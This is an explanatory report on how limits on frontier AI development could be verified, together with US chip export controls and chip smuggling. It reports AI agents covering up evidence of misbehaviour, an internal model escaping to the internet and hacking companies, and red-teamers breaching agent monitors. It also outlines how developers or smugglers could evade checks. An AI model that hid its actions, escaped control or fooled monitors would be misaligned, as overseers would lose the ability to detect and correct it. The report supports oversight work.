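1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
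2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights.
3. Inspectors take snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the matching records.
4. They re-run parts of the training to see whether the recorded data and settings really lead from one saved version of the model to the next.
5. Governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips outside the system.

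Inspectors can check a training run by repeating only part of it. If a developer had falsified 1% of its record, an inspector who re-ran 300 randomly chosen segments would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment in 10,000 was false, the same 300 checks would find one only 3% of the time. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch a developer that hides a large amount of training than one that slips in a small batch of forbidden data.

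The re-run won't match the original exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to keep its changes within that allowance. It could also tamper with the software that saves the snapshots. Nvidia already sells chips with a Confidential Computing feature, which protects data during processing and can prove what software is running. IFP thinks a more robust version could support verification.

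AI agents might alter the records. METR warned in October 2026 that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure. This kind of verification is therefore still partly vulnerable to deceptive models, though securing a log is a more ordinary engineering problem than designing a test that no model can recognise.

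Signed records would also help inspectors check compliance with a waiting period. A digital fingerprint of the finished weights could show when a model existed, and usage logs could show whether the same weights were running a week later. Inspectors would still have to find out what the model was being used for.

### The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work

If a rule limits training but not use, an inspector has to tell the two apart. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When a model answers customers, the chips work more independently, and demand changes with the time of day. An inspector could meter a data centre's power supply and infer which kind of work the chips are doing without seeing the model or the data.

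A developer could disguise training by running extra calculations to smooth out the pattern of power use. It might not have to, because modern training includes a lot of ordinary model use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. While the model is producing answers, its power use can closely resemble that of a model serving customers.

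Classification is even less help with a ban on AI-led research. Suppose the developer with 10,000 H100s is in a country that caps training runs at 10^26 operations and also forbids AI from running research. The inspector can check the cap for most of a year by counting chips. But on Monday a researcher might plan and run fifty small experiments on those chips, and on Tuesday the company's best model might plan and run fifty similar ones without any human involvement. The number of chips would be the same on both days, the power use would be about the same, and the records of the calculations could be almost identical. The model would need some computing power to plan its experiments, but that wouldn't identify AI-led research, because a model writing code for a customer needs computing power too.

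An inspector can check a cap on the largest training run from outside the company. The inspector has to read prompts and project records or talk to staff to check a ban on AI-led research, because that is where the evidence of whether a person or an AI planned the experiments is found. Checking a waiting period requires evidence from both outside and inside the company.

Companies are reluctant to show outsiders that material. IFP describes the idea of an AI inspector, a trusted AI system that would read a company's confidential records, report only whether the company has broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector's findings are correct and that the records stay secret. METR used AI agents to read evidence about the Hugging Face attack and said the agents were often unreliable.

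IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes a competition in which teams receive small clusters of chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and can win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. This would at least show how hard the methods are to cheat before a government relied on them. IFP also wants a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

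### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are available now and can see internal material that chips and power meters can't reveal. After Amodei proposed them in September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting some, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access."

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, an AI evaluator, access to its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside access. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information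 and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The most detailed public terms are those of Apollo Research, which will have people inside the company for four months. They differ considerably from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
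| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with safety colleagues | Approved staff; if others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
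| Redactions | Limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Both groups can tell readers how redactions have affected their work, and Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. They let readers tell whether the evaluators found no problem or could not investigate the question.

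The other three organisations have narrower or more technical tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model alignment, and that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help analyse models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.

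In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says their access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

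A team allowed to examine only one training run could easily miss forbidden work in another. As OpenAI describes the four assignments, none is to check whether the company kept to a pause or a waiting period. METR's broader role at Anthropic should let it check whether the company keeps its 14-day waiting period, but the published terms don't require it to.

Even with full access, inspectors would have a lot to check. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. He still prefers the METR arrangement to having none.

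Shorter visits suggest that even one or two people can find problems. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The companies rely on these systems to notice when an agent misbehaves, so an outside inspector who used their logs would be exposed to the same weaknesses.

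The redaction rules still need to be tested in practice. When METR separately studied the acceleration of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The new list of permitted redactions is shorter, but an exception for "certain model architecture details" could cover much of what makes research faster.

### Who pays, and what the White House Accord adds

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Donors pay for most of its work and committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR therefore has no fee to lose if it publishes a damaging report. However, the companies give it access and large amounts of free model use, and a company could decline to invite it back.

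Goodfire has a more commercial relationship with OpenAI, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These rules make conflicts visible, but a regulator could go further by choosing the evaluators and paying them from an industry levy.

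On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so companies can't be taken to court for breaking it.

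OpenAI has cited the Accord as a reason for its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the November programme may well satisfy the Accord, but he worries that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and not Altman's stronger promise. An agreement meant to raise standards could thus give a company a lower standard to meet. But Meta and xAI also signed it, and neither had made a promise like Altman's in September.

### Employees and whistleblowers

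Employees often know what a company is doing before any auditor does. An evaluator can ask several engineers separately when a training run ended, or who decides which experiments to run, and compare their answers with the logs. Von Arx says employees also help evaluators find what they have overlooked. A company can weaken interviews by choosing or coaching the participants. OpenAI's system of approved contacts makes such selection possible, even if the company doesn't intend to weaken the interviews.

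Whistleblowers can report problems without waiting to be interviewed. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and IFP thinks this could cover automated AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, illegal conduct or dangers to the public.

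These laws work best when a company has a clear duty and an employee can see the company breaking it. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of the risks from internal use. If Congress also required a waiting period, an engineer who saw a new model used for research on its third day would have a specific violation to report.

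Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage and can take years.

People have also exposed secret programmes in countries without such protections. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and Western governments learned much about the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. He defected well over a decade after the treaty came into force, so a state that needs to know about a breach within months can't count on a defector.

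Automation could make whistleblowing less reliable. If AI does most of the research at a company, fewer people will know enough to notice a violation. The companies that most seriously violated a ban on AI-led research would therefore have fewer employees able to report it.

### The comparison with arms control

States that limit their own AI development will want evidence that rivals are doing the same. Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that this evidence will be harder to get than it was under earlier arms agreements.

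He ranks weapons by how easily outsiders can detect work on them. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, which the IAEA can inspect, and tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the IAEA for a time. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but makers may have to order DNA sequences, test the agents on animals or vaccinate their own people. He considers AI the hardest to detect because it uses commercial chips, published methods and software that anyone can copy in seconds. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster can't be distinguished from running a weather forecast.

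Koonin also doubts that states would comply. Countries have repeatedly missed their climate targets when the costs became visible, and giving up AI could mean giving up military power and better medicine as well as money. He argues that democracies would keep an agreement in public view, while authoritarian states could treat it as optional.

His weather-forecast example is a weaker objection to a limit on the very largest training runs. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the 10^26 cap, and such a limit isn't meant to cover it. The runs it does cover need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are physical evidence an inspector can look for.

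That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After a little over three years, a developer could do with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^26, and about 3,200 H100s drawing only 4.5 megawatts could finish the run in 90 days. Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but then it would cover many more data centres and harmless projects.

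Supporters of verification don't claim that the tools are ready. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. IFP agrees that a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It wants less intrusive tools so that governments can restrict dangerous work without stopping everything else. It cites the precedent of Project Vela, an American programme to develop ways of checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests.

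*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, which combine features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and methods based on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If three independent methods each missed a breach half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The benefit is smaller if one evasion tactic defeats several methods at once. For example, a secret data centre would evade every device installed at the declared ones. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

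Verification doesn't have to catch every breach. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, considered it effective if it detected a militarily significant breach in time for a response. For AI, that could mean detecting the breach within a few months or less, so a method that takes a year to expose a forbidden training run may be too slow even if it is accurate.

Koonin notes that other Hoover Institution authors have similar concerns but reach different conclusions. The historian Niall Ferguson wants a rapid détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues doubt that past arms control is a good template. They propose a large coalition of governments and companies to assess threats and develop defences.

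Koonin supports domestic transparency and narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons. He expects more states to accept such bans because they would give up little benefit. But a narrower ban can be harder to verify. A model can design a nerve agent on the same chips that it uses for ordinary chemistry, and doing so takes far less computing power than a frontier training run. Koonin's preferred template is the screening of DNA orders, which works because somebody has to order the DNA. An equivalent check on chemical weapons would inspect purchases of ingredients, because outsiders could observe almost nothing of the computation that produced the design.

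## Chip export controls, their gaps and smuggling

Chip purchases, like DNA orders, give officials something to check, because nobody can train a frontier model without chips. Export controls rely on this dependence. They legally limit sending chips, chipmaking equipment, models or access to them to certain countries or persons. They can restrict developers in China, who aren't bound by American safety laws, and they don't require testing any model. An exporter needs to know how fast a chip is, who is buying it and where it is going.

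Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has nevertheless built chips that fall just under each export limit. The US government has tightened the limits, loosened them, then tightened them again. Chinese buyers have also found other ways to get computing power, some of them legal.

### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also sent the letter suspending Claude Fable 5, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They now cover four things:

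- Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them.
- High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS restricted it in December 2024, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.
- The equipment and software that factories use to make advanced chips.
- Since November 2026, chips for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

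TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, but American export controls still cover it because they extend to foreign products that depend on American technology. A seller may need a licence because of the destination or the buyer. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, before November, advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

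BIS can tighten or loosen the controls without changing which chips need a licence, because it can refuse almost every application for a type of chip or judge each one separately.

### Chips built to fall under the limit

BIS measures a chip's arithmetic speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second condition because training a large model requires linking thousands of chips.

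Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was as fast at arithmetic as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

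In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on data rates, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop companies from combining many small but fast chips, it also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

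Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. It was about 1% below the TPP limit and about 9% below the density limit.

| Chip | TPP | Data rate between chips (GB per second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
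| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but it reads its memory about 20% faster, at 4 terabytes a second. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 is much more useful for this task than its TPP suggests. It is also useful for the answer-producing part of reinforcement learning.

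Nvidia didn't falsify any measurement, and an inspector could have confirmed every figure in the table. A chip's specifications are much harder to fake than a model's test results, but a company can still design a chip to stay within the limits. BIS seems to have expected this. When the 2023 rules came out, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that BIS would update them at least once a year.

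A limit on each chip also doesn't limit how many a customer can buy. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* mentions a Reuters report that the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product. The cards comply with the controls and have a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card had a tenth of an H100's arithmetic speed (an assumption for illustration), the orders would match the total arithmetic speed of 300,000 H100s. They would be less useful than 300,000 H100s for training, since it is hard to make so many weaker chips work together efficiently.

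### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. By July the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. But the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

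In December 2025, President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced the presumption that applications for such chips would be denied with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's main American competitor, AMD, has a TPP of about 20,900, so it also falls just under the new TPP limit.

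Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. The sales could not use production capacity that American customers needed, and could not exceed half the quantity shipped to them. Buyers needed procedures for complying with export rules, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips passing through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

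Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for this change, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the decision on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the treadmill's third step, but with a different concern about rivals. When OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed their rules, they were worried that a rival would ignore such rules. The government relaxed its rule partly because it feared that denying China American chips would encourage China to build its own.

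Far fewer H200s reached China than the new policy allowed. The US government approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. Assuming a price of $30,000 a chip and no sales of other Hopper products, that would be 80,000 H200s. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China but did not explain why.

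Beijing was also restricting imports. CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. An earlier report in The Information suggested that Beijing might allow in fewer than 200,000 in total. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not yet sold all of the chips, or the stockpile figure may be wrong.

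The Chinese government seems to have limited legal imports of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026 more than the American government did. In an interview quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned throughout.

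### How chips are smuggled

Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, which sell them to distributors, cloud companies and other customers. A smuggler can enter this chain several steps away from Nvidia:

1. The smuggler sets up a shell company, or uses an existing one, in the United States or a third country where the purchase looks ordinary.
2. The company orders servers and signs a statement saying who will use them and where.
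3. A freight company delivers them to a warehouse, often in South-East Asia.
4. Workers repack or relabel the servers, and someone changes the customs documents to describe them as other goods.
5. The servers go to China, sometimes through another reseller.

American prosecutors have described most of these steps in recent cases. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork, and received more than $50 million from China. In a related case, prosecutors say workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. The department announced the cases on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

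In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with smuggling chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never sold any property. According to the indictment, 400 A100s reached China, and authorities stopped later shipments that included 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received almost $3.9 million from China.

A larger case followed in New York in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in South-East Asia. They allege that at least $510 million of servers went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the conspirators showed auditors non-working replicas in place of the missing machines. If the charges are true, counting the servers would not have revealed that any were missing.

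### How many chips?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 from press reports and other public evidence. They thought smugglers had probably brought 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip cost $30,000, the Texas case covers about 5,300 chips, or under 4% of that median, so prosecutors have probably dealt with only a small part of the trade.

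By the end of October 2026, according to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A server with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). These prices are some indirect evidence that the controls, together with Beijing's own restrictions, make chips scarce. High prices also make smuggling very profitable.

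If a smuggler can buy a Blackwell server for $500,000 and sell it in China for $3 million, one sale covers the purchase of six servers. Ignoring other costs, inspectors would therefore have to stop more than five in six to make smuggling unprofitable through seizures alone. The risk of prison deters some people, but mostly those American prosecutors can reach.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips. American officials had already claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using Blackwells. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, because the weights would probably look the same whether a developer smuggled the chips into China or rented them in Malaysia.

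Nvidia long denied that its advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a supply chain in which chips end up with "our customers’ customers’ customer" and said Nvidia had not knowingly broken the rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

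Much of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

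Whatever the investigations find, the case shows that a seller may not know where all its chips are. Nvidia could not establish this even though it had designed the chips and dealt directly with the buyer.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The early controls depended mainly on the destination, so a Chinese company could also get advanced chips without smuggling by having a subsidiary buy them in a country without restrictions. In October 2023, BIS began also considering where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. But in January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this left companies unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied. The Commerce Department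 addressed the gap for overseas subsidiaries in June 2026.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. A Malaysian company could buy thousands of H100s for its own data centre, and a developer in Beijing could use them over the internet without the chips entering China or a Chinese company owning them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies.

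The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or the other restricted countries. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on a data centre that wants Nvidia's next chips, but less well on one that is content with the chips it has.

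The threshold seems low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. If a training run achieves 40% of an H100's speed, as assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But the limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a Chinese developer could stay below it at 20 unconnected sites and still have about 15,000 H100s. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, but it could run finished models for customers or many smaller experiments.

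When the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to check whether their sites might count as linked, and to consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest. Companies learn to arrange their business around a threshold through ordinary legal advice like this.

The rule also depends on what the seller knows. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. A Chinese company could hide behind an intermediary, much as smugglers hide behind shell buyers. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, as it did with Fable 5.

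One exemption brings back the problem of distinguishing between kinds of computation. A data centre needs no licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. BIS considers these less dangerous, but they can run on the same chips as a language model. To verify the exemption, an inspector would have to examine what the customer was computing, because the chip's specifications, buyer and destination would not be enough to establish it.

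The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Smugglers could move to a sixth country, although BIS can add countries to the list. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

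It is too early to know how well this works. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips mattered to Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, but Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for its newest chips.

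The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS argues that renting computing power to Chinese companies from abroad has been illegal since October 2023, but it had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority. The House has passed the bill. A data-centre company could reasonably argue in court that BIS would not have needed a new law if the practice were already illegal.

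### Can a chip report where it is?

One way to detect smuggling is to have chips report their location. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore signals a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. It is probably within 1,000 kilometres, since signals travel more slowly through optical fibre. A smuggler can't make a chip look closer than it is, because they can only delay the reply, which makes it look farther away.

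A smuggler who extracted a chip's signing key could defeat the location check by putting the key on another device in Singapore, which would respond in place of the chip in Shenzhen. A chip that never responds might be in China, but it might also be broken or offline. The check works less well near a border, and it can't detect a Chinese developer renting a chip that is where it is supposed to be.

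Nvidia and others in its industry have objected to mandatory tracking, saying it was untested and might not be technically feasible. In August 2025, Nvidia also argued that hidden controls in its chips would be a gift to hackers. It had a commercial reason to worry, because China's internet regulator had just summoned it to explain suspected tracking features in its H20 chip.

The argument that tracking isn't feasible has become weaker. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking in his bill was technically possible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the software can track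 the location of chips for American government audits.

Tracking chips still requires inspectors, because somebody has to investigate when a chip stops responding. In 2025, BIS had only one export control officer for the whole of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. More officers could make surprise visits, compare serial numbers with sales records, and switch servers on to expose non-working replicas. But they need the host country's cooperation, and the buyer can refuse them entry, as Megaspeed refused Nvidia.

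### Three bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on these problems as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, approved their inclusion on 3 December, according to Eastland's anonymous sources. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but both chambers still had to vote on the final text and the president had to sign it.

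The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, but it leaves the department a lot of discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted bill text supports two criticisms. First, the department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of electronic location checks, and nothing requires the audits to be unannounced, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive. Second, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and a lot more chips will have left the United States by then.

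Under the Match Act, the United States would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop their sales of restricted chipmaking equipment to China, then impose its own controls on their companies if necessary. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned such companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would let them do so with American permission, which would give officials another rule they could tighten or relax.

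The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it has provisions against remote access. The president and the Commerce Department could no longer decide whether to allow those sales during the ban, but sales of the less advanced H200 would apparently still depend on licences. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the original House version, which would instead have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. The president could veto such a resolution, so a ban written into law is a firmer limit while it lasts.

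The Gain AI Act would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but in 2025 Nvidia and the White House helped to remove it from that year's defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had contributed to two of the three new bills but had endorsed none of them. China's Ministry of Commerce had already promised unspecified "countermeasures" in response to the rule on rented chips.

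## China's own chip production

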